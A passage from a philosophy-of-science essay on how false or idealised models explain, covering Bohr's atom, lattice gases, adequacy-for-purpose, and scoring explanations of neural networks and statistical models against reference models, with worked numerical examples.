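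Suppose that helping a partner lowers one's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, and that after each round there is a probability w of another. Two partners who help as long as the other does will each gain 2 per round, for an average total of 2/(1 − w). A cheat gains 3 in the first round and nothing after that, so cheating gains no more than helping if w is at least 1/3. To get from this result to a population of cooperators, modellers assume that strategies spread in proportion to their success. This assumption is false of both bacteria, which inherit genes, and governments, which inherit nothing. Adding genetics would make the model more accurate about bacteria, but it would no longer apply to governments or show the pattern the two have in common.

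Which pattern is worth showing depends on the research. In North America, mountain bluebirds settle in burnt areas after a wildfire, and the more aggressive western bluebirds later displace them. One biologist may want to know how changes in resources draw western bluebirds in. Another may want to know why some western bluebirds colonise new areas while others stay where they are. Only the first can treat all western bluebirds as alike. Potochnik (2018), in *Idealization and Many Aims*, accepts that researchers may idealise even factors that make a difference, provided these are unimportant to their immediate interests. She disagrees here with Strevens, who holds that the true causal structure determines which factors a model may misrepresent.

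She still holds that the idealised model as a whole should be approximately true of what it represents, even though its individual assumptions need not be, and that the pattern must really occur in the phenomenon.

In *True Enough* (2017), Catherine Elgin compares models to samples. A paint card has a colour, a size and a shape, but a decorator uses it to show only the colour. Elgin says the card exemplifies its colour, meaning that it has the colour and draws attention to it. Similarly, an ideal gas, whose molecules take up no space and never attract one another, exemplifies a relation between pressure, volume and temperature that nearly holds for real gases. Elgin calls such models felicitous falsehoods. They are true enough if their departures from the truth don't matter for the purpose they serve.

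Elgin does not require each statement in an account to be true, but she requires the account as a whole to answer to the facts. A paint card is no use if the paint in the tin is a different colour, and you can't tell from the card whether it is. Physicists can compare the ideal gas with real gases by measuring the real ones. Such a comparison is harder for the two correlated normal variables. One model exemplifies influence from X to Y and the other from Y to X, and each is a good sample of the direction it exemplifies.

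### Bohr's atom

Alisa Bokulich's account has a more definite test. Her best-known example is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of hydrogen, in which an electron circles the nucleus in one of a series of permitted orbits. The energy of the nth orbit is −13.6/n² electronvolts, and the atom emits light when the electron drops to a lower orbit. A drop from the third orbit to the second releases 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9) = 1.89 electronvolts as red light with a wavelength of 656 nanometres. Drops to the second orbit from the fourth and fifth give 486 and 434 nanometres. Spectroscopists had measured these lines, which belong to the Balmer series, long before Bohr. But according to modern quantum mechanics, electrons do not travel in such orbits.

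Bokulich holds that the model nonetheless explains the series. According to Lawler and Sullivan's *Model Explanation versus Model-Induced Explanation*, her 2011 account requires the model's counterfactual structure to match that of the real system in the relevant respects, which means the model must be right about how the explanandum would have differed if certain other things had been different. Bohr's model meets this requirement. It implies that doubling the charge of the nucleus would make all the energies four times as large, which would move the red line to 164 nanometres, in the ultraviolet. Physicists find the line there in helium atoms that have lost one electron, whose nuclei have twice the charge of hydrogen's. The model is wrong about other things, such as the angular momentum of the electron in hydrogen's lowest state, which it gives as one unit when the correct figure is zero.

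Bokulich therefore adds that people must be justified in using the model. They have to specify where it applies and show that the explanandum falls within that area. For Bohr's model, quantum mechanics provides the justification, since it gives the same energies for any atom with a single electron. Physicists may therefore go on using Bohr's model, but people who have no better theory need another source of justification, such as experiments on ionised helium. Without a better theory or an experiment, they cannot tell whether a model meets Bokulich's condition.

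The condition also leaves open whether the orbits are real. Verreault-Julien (2021), in *Factive inferentialism and the puzzle of model-based explanation*, argues that drawing explanatory counterfactual conclusions from a model does not show that the model represents the world accurately. Bokulich can accept this, because she requires the counterfactuals to be true, but not the model that generates them.

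She also believes that accuracy can hinder explanation. Some rivers divide into shallow channels that split and rejoin. The best predictions come from simulations that include as many physical processes as computers can handle, but these simulations are too complex to give much insight into why the channels form. In her view, they do not explain the pattern, even though they are closer to the truth than simpler models that do.

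### A fluid on a grid

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice defend models that are much less realistic than Bohr's. One example is the lattice gas, in which identical particles move on a grid where every point has six neighbours. At each time step, every particle moves to a neighbouring point, and no two particles at the same point may move in the same direction. If two particles meet head-on, they leave in opposite directions along one of the other two lines through that point. If three meet at equal angles, each goes back the way it came. These collisions never change the number of particles or their total momentum.

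A lattice gas is unlike any real fluid. But if we drive one along a channel between two walls and average over large blocks of points, the momentum is greatest in the middle and falls off towards the walls in a parabola, as it does in water flowing slowly and smoothly through a pipe.

The parabola is easy to derive for the channel. Let the walls be at a distance a from the middle, let f be the driving force on each unit of fluid, and let u be the speed at a distance y from the middle. Consider the strip of fluid that extends a distance y to either side of the middle. In steady flow this strip is not speeding up, so it must lose momentum through its two faces as fast as the driving force supplies it. If the loss through each face is proportional to how steeply the speed changes there, with the viscosity μ as the constant, then

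−μ du/dy = fy

and, since the fluid is at rest at the walls,

u = f(a² − y²)/2μ

Halfway from the middle to a wall, the speed is three quarters of its maximum. Viscosity affects how fast the fluid flows but not the shape of the curve, so water, oil and the lattice gas all produce the same parabola. The derivation does not depend on any details about molecules. It assumes that momentum is conserved, passes only between neighbouring layers, and spreads without favouring any direction. Batterman and Rice call these features conservation, locality and symmetry.

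Some details of the grid matter. Suppose the grid is square, with four directions, and particles that meet head-on turn through a right angle. Particles moving along the channel then stay in their own row, and particles moving across it carry no momentum along it. A head-on collision adds or removes equal and opposite amounts of momentum in a row, so the row's total stays the same. Momentum along the channel therefore never passes between rows, so the walls cannot slow the flow and the parabolic velocity profile does not appear. On the six-way grid, momentum does pass between rows, because a particle moving at 60 degrees to the channel carries half a unit of momentum along it.

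Batterman and Rice (2014) argue in *Minimal Model Explanations* that the lattice gas explains fluid flow because there is an account of why its many differences from fluids don't matter, not because it shares features with them. Physicists obtain such an account by renormalisation, in which they replace each small block of a system with its average, rescale the result and repeat. This gradually removes details that do not affect large-scale behaviour.

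Coins and dice give a simple version of the procedure. A coin scores +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and a die's scores are rescaled so that they also have mean 0 and variance 1. Each step replaces the score with the sum of two independent copies of it, divided by √2, which leaves the mean and variance unchanged. The average fourth power of the score roughly measures the shape of the distribution. It starts at 1 for the coin and goes to 2, 2.5 and 2.75, while for the die it starts at 1.73 and goes to 2.37, 2.68 and 2.84. Both sequences approach 3, the value for a bell curve, which the procedure leaves unchanged. By the later stages, the two distributions are hard to tell apart. Systems that converge in this way belong to the same universality class, which *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* defines as a set of systems that behave similarly despite possibly drastic differences in their physical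 features.

### Lange's objections

Marc Lange's reply, *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015), raises three objections. One is that the account doesn't capture the direction of explanation. If the lattice gas explains the behaviour of water because both are in the same universality class, water should explain the behaviour of the lattice gas for the same reason, but no scientist uses water that way. Lange also argues that belonging to a universality class is itself a feature the model shares with the fluid, so the account may turn out to be a version of the view it opposes.

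Lange's remaining objection is to what Batterman and Rice require of an explanation. They say that pointing to shared features is not enough, because an explanation must also show why these features are necessary, why the other details are irrelevant, and why such different systems share the features. Lange replies that an explanation of a fluid's behaviour by a symmetry is not incomplete just because someone can ask why the symmetry holds.

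*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends Batterman and Rice by arguing that Lange has mistaken what they want to explain. They want to explain why many different systems behave alike, not why water in a particular pipe behaves as it does. The lattice gas is one of those systems, and the mathematical argument that puts them all in one class explains its behaviour too. The question of why the model explains the water, rather than the water explaining the model, therefore does not arise.

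This answers the first objection, but it means the false model no longer explains anything. The model helps to raise a question, and the explanation comes from an argument that is supposed to be true of real fluids. Lange seems to be right about the second objection. The parabola follows from conservation, locality and symmetry, which water and the lattice gas share. The square grid fails because momentum cannot spread across it as it does in water. The third objection holds for explaining the flow in one pipe, since the derivation above is complete without an account of why momentum is conserved. But someone who uses a lattice gas to learn about water needs to know that the details of the grid don't matter, because otherwise the matching curves could be a coincidence.

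### Truths drawn from false models

Under the factivity requirement, whatever explains, or is understood, must be true. Its defenders accept that scientists use false models but deny that the falsehoods are part of the resulting explanations. According to Potochnik, Kareem Khalifa takes a moderate position that he calls quasi-factivism, on which understanding requires an approximately true explanation and idealisations are scaffolding that helps human minds reach it. In a 2019 paper, Khalifa and Emily Sullivan argued that the value of these falsehoods is practical, because they make the work easier but are not part of what anyone comes to understand.

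Lawler and Sullivan support this reply by distinguishing model explanations from model-induced explanations. In a model explanation, the core of the model's content is also the core of the explanation. In a model-induced explanation, building or using the model was decisive in finding the explanation, but the explanation need not mention the model. They argue that the best-known examples of false models that explain are all cases of model-induced explanation.

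Honeybees, for example, often leave a patch of flowers with their honey stomachs only partly full, although one might expect them to take all they can carry. Biologists built a model in which natural selection favours bees that get the most energy for the energy they spend. It reproduced when real bees leave, which rival models did not. The model falsely assumes an arbitrarily large population, generations that never overlap and constant selection pressure. The explanation is just that bees maximise energy efficiency rather than the rate at which they take in energy, and a teacher could give it to someone who had never heard of the model.

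Lawler and Sullivan treat the lattice gas in the same way. Membership in one universality class may explain why different fluids behave alike, but it doesn't explain why the flow in a pipe is parabolic, and neither explanation contains particles hopping on a grid. Their verdict depends on what they count as the core of the model, and they admit they give no full account of this. They are right if the core of the lattice gas is its six directions of motion and discrete time steps. If the core is conservation, locality and symmetry, then it is identical to the core of the explanation, and the lattice gas does give a model explanation. That would not help their opponents, though, because the core of the model would then be true.

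Potochnik replies that idealisations do more than help people find explanations. The assumption that strategies spread in proportion to their success represents bacteria as simpler than they are, and in doing so conveys that their real system of inheritance does not stop them from fitting the pattern. She also says that requiring explanations to be true does not account for why scientists keep idealised explanations when better approximations are available, why they have several explanations of one phenomenon, or why those explanations reflect the interests of the people who produced them.

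A defender of factivity can agree with most of this. The assumption about inheritance conveys something true, and the practical advantages that Sullivan and Khalifa describe could account for scientists' habits. Adrian Currie has pointed out that scientists say many true things about patterns, even if they say little that is strictly true of phenomena. Potochnik agrees, but objects that scientists set out to explain the phenomena, and no real gas consists of point particles. She concedes that one could keep factivity, but argues against it because it draws attention away from what idealisations contribute. Both sides therefore require an explanation to include something true about the causal pattern, but they disagree about whether to count the false assumption as part of the explanation.

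Spagnesi, in *Truth, Understanding, and Normativity in Scientific Models*, accepts factivity but thinks that getting true explanations out of a model is not enough. If a community used an astrological model to explain how people behave, and by luck all the explanations it yielded were true, the community still would not seem to understand human behaviour. Similarly, if a partygoer dressed as a fireman guesses correctly that faulty wiring burned down your house, neither of you understands why it burned. Spagnesi concludes that how people get an explanation from a model matters, and that a genuine model must serve as a standard with which they systematically compare phenomena. Physicists use the ideal gas this way when they learn about the forces between molecules by studying how far, and under what conditions, real gases depart from it.

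This use of the ideal gas is close to that of a reference model, although physicists compare gases with it, not explanations. It is less clear that systematic comparison solves the problem of luck, since an astrologer could compare people with their horoscopes just as systematically. The difference is presumably that the departures she recorded would form no useful pattern, which is a fact about how well the model performs.

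### Judging a model by the job it has to do

Wendy Parker deals with luck more simply. In *Model Evaluation* (2020), she counts a model as adequate for a purpose in a particular instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose, and as adequate for a type of use if uses of that type are very likely to achieve it. The astrological model is adequate in the instances where it happens to be right, but it is not adequate for the type of use, because its next explanation will probably be wrong.

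For Parker, a type of use includes a user, a method, circumstances and a purpose as well as a model and its target, and the model must suit all of these at once. Very accurate equations can be inadequate for explaining something if they are too complicated for the user to pick out the explanatory information. A false assumption in a forecasting model may amplify the usual errors in the starting data, so that the model fails with one method of estimating those data and succeeds with another. With the figures from the first section, the vacuum model of a falling body gives the speed to within 10 per cent for about the first 1.9 seconds, so it is adequate for someone who needs that accuracy for shorter falls but not for someone who studies longer ones.

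Parker describes several ways to test whether a model is adequate for a purpose. One is to look at how the model works. A climate model that leaves out currents within the ocean, for example, is inadequate for finding out how those currents will change. Another, which Parker calls direct testing, is to try the model on a sample of the uses evaluators care about. Suppose forecasters use a model to predict whether the sea will rise above a dangerous level during a hurricane, and it is right about all 30 storms in a random sample. A model that was wrong one time in ten would manage this only about 4 per cent of the time, so the forecasters have fairly good evidence that theirs does better. They can run this test without knowing the true causal model of a storm, because they only have to observe how high the water came.

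Often nobody can directly test whether a model is adequate for its purpose. Engineers do not want to wait for a nuclear reactor accident to find out whether their model can predict where radioactive material will spread. They can test it indirectly by checking how well it predicts the spread of other materials in other places, but if the land around the reactor is hillier than at the test sites, success there is weak evidence that the model will work at the reactor. Parker's main example is a model that researchers built to compare water policies for the Rhine delta up to the end of this century. They checked whether the model correctly placed past water levels above or below the thresholds at which damage begins. They also altered the dikes in the model and asked experts and local interested parties whether the resulting changes in flood damage were plausible. This check compares the model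 with what people already believe about the causes of floods, so it would miss any error that the experts shared.

Testing one part of a model at a time can also mislead. Two large errors may cancel, so a mistake in one component does not show that the whole model is inadequate, and correcting it may make the predictions worse. A model that is inadequate for one purpose may still be adequate for another. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) gives the example of climate scientists who gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables.

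Joel Katzav doubts that this approach is useful for climate science, because nobody can establish that a model is adequate for predicting the climate decades ahead within a stated margin. Parker answers that evaluators can switch to an easier purpose, such as finding out what might happen. Another problem arises when evaluators don't know the purpose. *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis 2026) uses a case from research on microbes to argue that adequacy for a purpose can be a poor test of processed data when the people who produce the data are not the people who use them.

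Parker holds that how true a model must be depends on its purpose. If a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950, the model is adequate in that instance only if the scientist's conclusion is correct. Some purposes also require being right for the right reasons. For example, the purpose may be to predict an event by taking account of the main factors that determine it. Parker notes that what counts as successfully explaining something depends on one's view of explanation, so evaluators must decide what counts as success before they start. Her account therefore cannot replace a theory of good explanation, because it cannot be applied to explanations without one.

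For the two correlated normal variables, which models are adequate depends on the purpose. All three of the earlier models are adequate for predicting Y from an observed value of X. For raising Y by changing X, the model in which X causes Y is adequate only if X really does cause Y. "Explaining why Y is high" could belong with either purpose. If an explanation only has to make Y expected, any of the three models will do, but then a falling barometer must also count as an explanation of rain. Explaining what brought Y about requires a true causal claim.

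## Scoring an explanation against a reference model

Parker leaves evaluators to decide what counts as a successful explanation. One way to decide is to list the causal questions that matter, answer each from both the explanation and a reference model, and measure how far apart the answers are. This expresses relative adequacy as a number, which people can use to rank explanations if they agree on the questions, the reference model and the measure of distance. Scoring is easiest for artificial neural networks, because their operators can look up the right answers.

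### Average error over a set of questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a very general version of such a score. Its reference is a causal model C of the network itself, whose variables are the network's internal values and whose equations are the calculations that link them. Before explaining anything, a researcher chooses:

- a probability distribution μ over causal questions, such as "what would the output be if this internal value were 1?", with more probability on the questions that matter more
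- a class of admissible explanations, such as all linear rules or all small parts of the network
- a measure of error D, which gives the distance between two answers to the same question

Let q(C) be the network's answer to question q, and let S(e, q) be the answer that follows from explanation e. The score of e is its expected error:

L(e) = Σ μ(q) D(q(C), S(e, q))

where the sum runs over the questions. The best explanation is the admissible one with the lowest L. If even the best one has a high L, no explanation of the permitted kind answers the questions well. If several share the lowest L, the task does not identify a single explanation, and the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one.

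Several established methods are special cases. A probe, for example, is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input, such as whether a film review is favourable, from the network's internal values. Its accuracy is 1 − L when the questions concern only which internal values go with which reviews, the admissible explanations are linear rules, and each mistake counts as 1. A high accuracy shows that the internal values contain the information, but not that the network uses it, because none of the questions tested that. The paper lists confusing the two among the common failures of research on neural networks.

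The paper regards the best explanation as an objective matter once a researcher has chosen the questions, the class of admissible explanations and the measure. For a given network, the formula then gives each admissible explanation one value of L, whoever calculates it. Someone who dislikes the result can object to those choices, but not to the ranking that follows from them. This is less than a realist wants, since the ranking depends heavily on the choices. The world still has a definite role, because the network determines every q(C).

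Judgments of an explanation would remain relative even if researchers knew everything about the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare someone who studies a neural network to a physicist who knows the fundamental particles perfectly and can measure and move every atom at will, but who still would not automatically understand the weather. Two researchers with the same complete description of a network can reasonably set different tasks for an explanation because they may want different things from it.

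### Two paths to one output

An example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is small enough to calculate in full. An input X is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Two internal nodes copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1:

A = X

B = X

Y = max(A, B)

The admissible explanations are circuits, which are sets of internal nodes proposed as the explanation of the output. We derive a circuit's predictions by fixing every node outside it at 0. For instance, the circuit {A} implies that Y always equals A, regardless of any intervention on B. There are four circuits, including the empty one, which implies that Y is always 0. A circuit's error on a question is the proportion of inputs for which it gives the wrong output.

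| Question | Network's output | Error of {A} | Error of {B} | Error of {A, B} | Error of the empty circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour | X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| do(A=0) | X | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| do(A=1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| do(B=0) | X | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| do(B=1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average, all five weighted equally | | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |

{A}, {B} and {A, B} all predict ordinary behaviour without error. But they are incompatible, because {A} implies that switching A off would switch the output off, while {B} implies that it would make no difference. When all five questions are weighted equally, {A, B} scores best.

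Scientists often break ties by preferring the simpler explanation. Doing so here rules out {A, B}, the only circuit that is right about everything, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping the labels A and B turns {A} into {B} without changing the network's equations, so any measure of simplicity that ignores labels must give both circuits the same value. The same is true of any other preference that treats the two nodes alike. Favouring A, perhaps because its label comes earlier in the alphabet, would break the tie for a reason unrelated to the network.

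Simplicity can decide between {A} and {A, B} only if someone chooses how much weight to give it. Suppose each node in a circuit adds a penalty λ to its score. With the five questions weighted equally, {A} scores 0.2 + λ and {A, B} scores 2λ, so {A} has the better (lower) score whenever λ is above 0.2. A researcher who needs short explanations may have good reason to set λ that high, and the result is objective once she has.

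Adding questions is a better remedy for this kind of tie. A circuit that answers a long list of questions perfectly also answers any part of the list perfectly, so extending the list can never increase the number of perfect explanations. But if no admissible explanation is perfect, changing the questions can change which one scores best. Suppose only single-node circuits are admissible. Someone who mainly wants to know what happens when A is switched off should choose {B}, which makes no mistakes about that, while someone more interested in what happens when A is forced on should choose {A}.

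In this network, we could see in advance which interventions would separate the circuits. But according to the paper, finding those interventions is an unsolved problem in larger networks, where exhaustive searches have found many tied circuits.

### Matching the steps as well as the output

Two calculators can multiply by different methods and always give the same answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think an explanation of either one should describe its method. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful to a network, over some distribution of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it gives at each layer closely match the network's own. They distinguish this from behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the outputs match.

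The definition can distinguish between circuits that have the same outputs. The circuit {A} always gives the right output, but it sets B to 0, which is wrong half the time. It therefore matches three quarters of the internal values, while the empty circuit matches half and {A, B} matches all of them. Computing these fractions requires no interventions.

But an explanation can match the network's values and still get its causes wrong. Suppose engineers alter the network so that Y = A, while B goes on copying X with no effect on the output. On every ordinary input, A, B and Y take the same values as before, so an explanation with the old equation, Y = max(A, B), still matches at every step, and so does one with Y = B. Setting B to 1 when X is 0 would show that both are wrong, because they predict an output of 1 and the real output would stay at 0. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want a faithful explanation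 to describe the mechanisms that the network uses, but their definition does not ensure this, because it compares values only on inputs from the chosen distribution. The correlated normal variables raised the same problem, which arises here even though every part of the system can be inspected. Comparing the intermediate values under interventions too would fix this, and would make the definition a case of L in which the questions cover every layer.

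The definition also needs a way to translate between an explanation and a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the variables worth citing are generally features rather than single nodes, and that researchers have to posit and discover these features, as physicists did with subatomic particles. An explanation in terms of features gives no values for individual nodes until someone specifies which patterns of internal values correspond to which features.

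### Average error and worst error

Translation of this kind is central to *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019), which examines how well a coarse causal model approximates a detailed one. One example is El Niño, the periodic warming of the equatorial Pacific. The detailed model contains wind speeds and sea temperatures at many points on a grid. The coarse model has one variable for the wind pattern and one for the temperature pattern, and El Niño is one value of the temperature variable.

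A function τ translates each detailed state into a coarse one. To test the coarse model, we work out the effect of an intervention on the winds in two ways. We can compute the resulting temperatures in the detailed model and translate them with τ, or translate the intervention first and compute its result in the coarse model. If the two results always match, the coarse model is an exact abstraction of the detailed one. If not, Beckers and colleagues measure the distance between the two results and take the largest distance over all permitted interventions and background conditions, using the most favourable translation of the background conditions. If this largest distance is at most α, the coarse model is an α-approximate abstraction.

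A graded measure like this avoids the problem with Karimi's all-or-nothing standard of accuracy. If X causes Y, the model with 0.79 in place of 0.8 gets the mean of Y under do(X=2) wrong by only 0.02, while the model with a hidden common cause gets it wrong by 1.6. Beckers and colleagues compare their approach with a measure from Peters and Bühlmann, which, as they restate it, counts the pairs of variables for which two models give different effects of one on the other. Each model differs from the truth on exactly one pair, so this measure rates them as equally bad.

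Whether to use the average error or the largest depends on the consequences of mistakes. The vacuum model of a falling body from the first section overestimates speed by 0.47 metres per second after one second and by 36 after ten. If 99 falls in 100 last one second and the rest last ten, the average error is 0.8 metres per second and the largest is 36. The average is enough for a physics teacher, but a parachute designer needs to know the largest error.

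The largest error can also be uninformative. In the network with two paths, {A} is completely wrong about the output when X is 0 and someone sets B to 1, so its largest error over all questions and inputs is 1. The empty circuit's largest error is also 1, so this measure cannot distinguish a circuit that describes half the mechanism from one that describes none of it. For models that assign probabilities to background conditions, Beckers and colleagues define a compromise that averages the error over those conditions for each intervention, then takes the largest average. {A} and {B} each score 0.5 on this measure, and the empty circuit scores 1. They also define a measure of how often the error exceeds a stated size.

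Scoring is also difficult because there are often many ways to set a coarse variable. Suppose a coarse model of a greenhouse implies that all the seedlings survive at an average temperature of 70°F. If a heater with a fan warms the greenhouse evenly, the prediction is right. But someone could also reach that average by heating one half to 130°F and cooling the other to 10°F, which would kill all the seedlings. Judged by this worst case, the model looks useless. Beckers and colleagues, who discuss a similar example of a heated room, let the modeller assign a probability to each detailed way of carrying out a coarse intervention. If the chance of such uneven heating is one in a thousand, the expected loss is one seedling in a thousand.

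These probabilities serve the same purpose as McDonald's modal profiles. "She pecks at red chips" has no error as a model of the pigeon in a yard where every red chip is scarlet. For a buyer whose red chips are scarlet only a quarter of the time, it is wrong about three red chips in four. The modeller also chooses the distance between states. For example, a researcher who does not care about predicting people's height can give that variable no weight. Beckers and colleagues leave this choice open, although they say it makes a crucial difference to how good an approximation is.

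### Simple models of a single case

Researchers were already scoring explanations of machine-learning systems in much this way in 2016, when Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME. It explains a single prediction of a system whose workings may be hidden. Let f be the system and x the case to explain. From a class of simple models, such as linear ones with few terms, LIME chooses the model g that minimises

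Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over artificial inputs z, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity. Each question has the form "what does the system output for input z?" The weight π(z) determines how much that question matters, and it falls as z gets further from x. The error is the squared difference between the answers.

*Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure that LIME shares with several later methods. These methods sample inputs around the case being explained, record the system's output for each, optionally weight the inputs by their closeness to the case, and fit a simple model to the result. They differ mainly in how they sample and weight, and these choices can reverse an explanation.

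Suppose we use a straight line to explain the output of f(x) = x³ − 3x at x = 0. If we sample evenly between −r and r and weight all the inputs equally, the best-fitting slope is 0.6r² − 3. With r = 1 the slope is −2.4, so the explanation is that raising x lowers the output. With r = 3 the slope is +2.4, so the explanation is that raising x raises the output. Each line is the best fit for its own range. Poyiadzi and colleagues found the same effect with a neural network trained to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. As they narrowed the neighbourhood around one case, the simple model's coefficient for one of the two features changed from positive to negative, and the simple model agreed with the network more often.

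A smaller neighbourhood makes a simple model more accurate but less useful, because the model covers fewer cases. Poyiadzi and colleagues call this range of cases coverage, and prefer the model with more coverage when two are equally accurate and equally simple. They recommend examining several neighbourhood sizes instead of looking for a single right one. This would at least show that the sign of the slope depends on the neighbourhood, which a person who saw only one of the two lines would not suspect.

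In *Machine Learning Explanations by Surrogate Causal Models (MaLESCaMo)*, Termine, Antonucci and Facchini imagine Peter, a low-paid factory worker whose bank's classifier rejects his loan application. He may be given the correct explanation that the classifier would have accepted him on a higher salary. But to earn more he would probably have to change jobs, and the classifier may also take his job into account. Termine and colleagues therefore propose fitting a surrogate causal model to cases near Peter's, so that the explanation accounts for how changing one feature affects the others. Because the data usually fit several causal graphs, someone who knows the field has to choose among them.

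This is a sensible aim, but the nearby cases are artificial. The researcher makes them by altering Peter's features, so the link between job and salary among them depends partly on how she altered them. She can use the bank's classifier to find out which of these invented applicants would get a loan, but not how changing jobs affects pay. The explanation needs a reference model of the labour market for that, and nobody has the true model.

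### When the reference is itself only a model

Engineers often work with a chain of such references. To study a wing, they may simulate the air flowing round it. If the simulation is slow, they fit a faster statistical model, called an emulator, to its results and then explain the emulator. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, warn that an emulator adds uncertainty, hypotheses and complexity of its own. Some of the uncertainty is easy to track. If an explanation's figures for lift are always within 2 newtons of the emulator's, and the emulator's are always within 3 newtons of the simulation's, the explanation is within 5 newtons of the simulation. Neither number measures how closely the simulation matches real air flow.

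In 1994, José Bernardo and Adrian Smith sorted model comparison problems into three kinds. In an M-closed problem, one of the candidate models is true, but no one knows which. In an M-open problem, the analyst neither assumes that any candidate is true nor builds a stand-in for the truth. Descriptions of the third kind differ. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, call it M-completed. On their description, the analyst gives up the idea of a true model but builds a reference model, which she believes to be the best available description of future observations, and uses it almost as if it were true. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) calls it M-complete and assumes that a true model exists outside the list of candidates. On that reading, distance from the reference model estimates distance from the truth, whereas Piironen and Vehtari's description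 does not require a true model to exist.

One justification for using a false model like this comes from *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* (Nott, Drovandi and Frazier, 2023), which calls a model correctly specified if the analyst is happy to act as if it is correct. The paper borrows the analogy of a clock that keeps good but not perfect time, which we call correct if its inaccuracy does not matter for our purposes. In *Advances in projection predictive inference*, McLatchie, Rögnvaldsson and colleagues (2023) suggest checking how far the conclusions depend on assumptions made before seeing the data, whether data simulated from the model resemble the real data, and how well the model predicts observations left out when fitting it.

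A model that passes may still be too complicated or too expensive to use. One of McLatchie and colleagues' examples is the prediction of body fat from 13 measurements of 251 people, some of which require someone to go round with a tape measure. The aim is a smaller model that predicts almost as well. In a method that goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1968, and which statisticians now call projection, one fits the small model to the reference model's predictions and not to the data. Nott and colleagues describe this as "fitting to the fit". The usual measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the reference model gives outcome y the probability p(y) and the small model gives it q(y), the divergence is

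KL = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

It is 0 if the two models give every outcome the same probability, and grows as the small model gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under the reference model.

For example, suppose a reference model relates income to schooling S and parents' wealth W, all measured in units that make their variances 1:

income = 0.6S + 0.3W + noise

Suppose also that each extra unit of schooling goes with an extra half unit of parental wealth on average, at every level of schooling. The best coefficient for a model that contains only schooling is then 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75. This smaller model is wrong by the standard of the reference model because it leaves out wealth, but a coefficient of 0.75 makes it least wrong. When statisticians fit a wrong model to the actual distribution of the data, they call the corresponding parameter value pseudo-true.

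*Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) argues that statisticians should treat all their models as best approximations in this sense, and points out that the discrepancy between such a model and the data does not disappear with more data. It also stresses that the best approximation depends on which inputs occur. For the straight lines fitted to x³ − 3x, sampling a wider range changed the slope from −2.4 to +2.4. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) therefore proposes calling a quantity like a slope well-specified for a set of data if it stays the same whatever the distribution of inputs.

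The income model passes this test, since its coefficient is 0.75 whether we sample people with little schooling or a lot. But giving people an extra unit of schooling would not make their parents richer, so the reference model predicts that their income would rise by only 0.6 on average. The small model overstates this effect by a quarter. In terms of L, the reference model and the class of admissible explanations are the same in both cases, but the best coefficient is 0.75 for questions about ordinary data and 0.6 for questions about interventions on schooling. McLatchie and colleagues warn that projection alone does not yield valid causal conclusions. For those, every small model must include the variables needed to separate the effect of interest from other influences, which here means parental wealth. If we only want to know the effect, they advise using the reference model directly.

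Jérôme Dupuis and Christian Robert proposed in 2003 to measure how much a small model retains:

explanatory power = 1 − (divergence of the small model from the reference) / (divergence of an empty model from the reference)

An empty model has no input variables. In the income example, if we hold the size of the noise fixed, the divergence is proportional to the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. This is 0.0675 for the model with schooling alone and 0.63 for the empty model, so schooling alone has an explanatory power of 0.89. Dupuis and Robert suggested choosing the simplest model with enough explanatory power, for example 90 per cent, and schooling alone falls just short of that. The name "explanatory power" overstates what the measure captures, because it doesn't account for interventions. A model that predicted income equally well from house size would have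 the same explanatory power.

Piironen and Vehtari consider scoring against a reference model unreliable, even as a guide to prediction, when the reference is not the truth. Suppose the true effect is 0.7, the reference model estimates 0.8, and a simpler model estimates 0.65. The simpler model is closer to the truth but gets a lower score because it disagrees with the reference.

In practice, a good reference model can still help. Piironen and Vehtari simulated data in which 15 of 100 variables mattered, and compared ways of selecting a smaller model. Their reference was an average of many linear models, each weighted by its probability given the data. No method found a smaller model that predicted new data better than the reference did. Selecting directly by estimated performance on held-out data often led to overfitted models, which fit noise as well as real patterns. Projection was much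 less prone to this. However, the simulated data came from a linear model of the kind included in the average, so the reference contained a close approximation of the true model.

Faults in a reference model carry over to the models projected from it. McLatchie and colleagues simulated an experiment with a treatment and 70 other variables, 10 of which affected the outcome. When the reference model started from vague assumptions about how large each variable's effect could be, the projected models understated the uncertainty in the treatment's effect. Their uncertainty estimates were about right when the reference model started from assumptions that gave better predictions.

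The checks on a reference model mostly concern prediction, so they do not help with the two correlated normal variables. We can use any of the three earlier models as the reference and score the others on the mean of Y where X happens to be 2, the mean of Y under do(X=2), and the mean of X under do(Y=2). If the questions have equal weight, the average errors are:

| Model to be scored | Reference: X causes Y | Reference: Y causes X | Reference: hidden common cause |
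|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0 | 1.07 | 0.53 |
| Y causes X | 1.07 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Hidden common cause | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |

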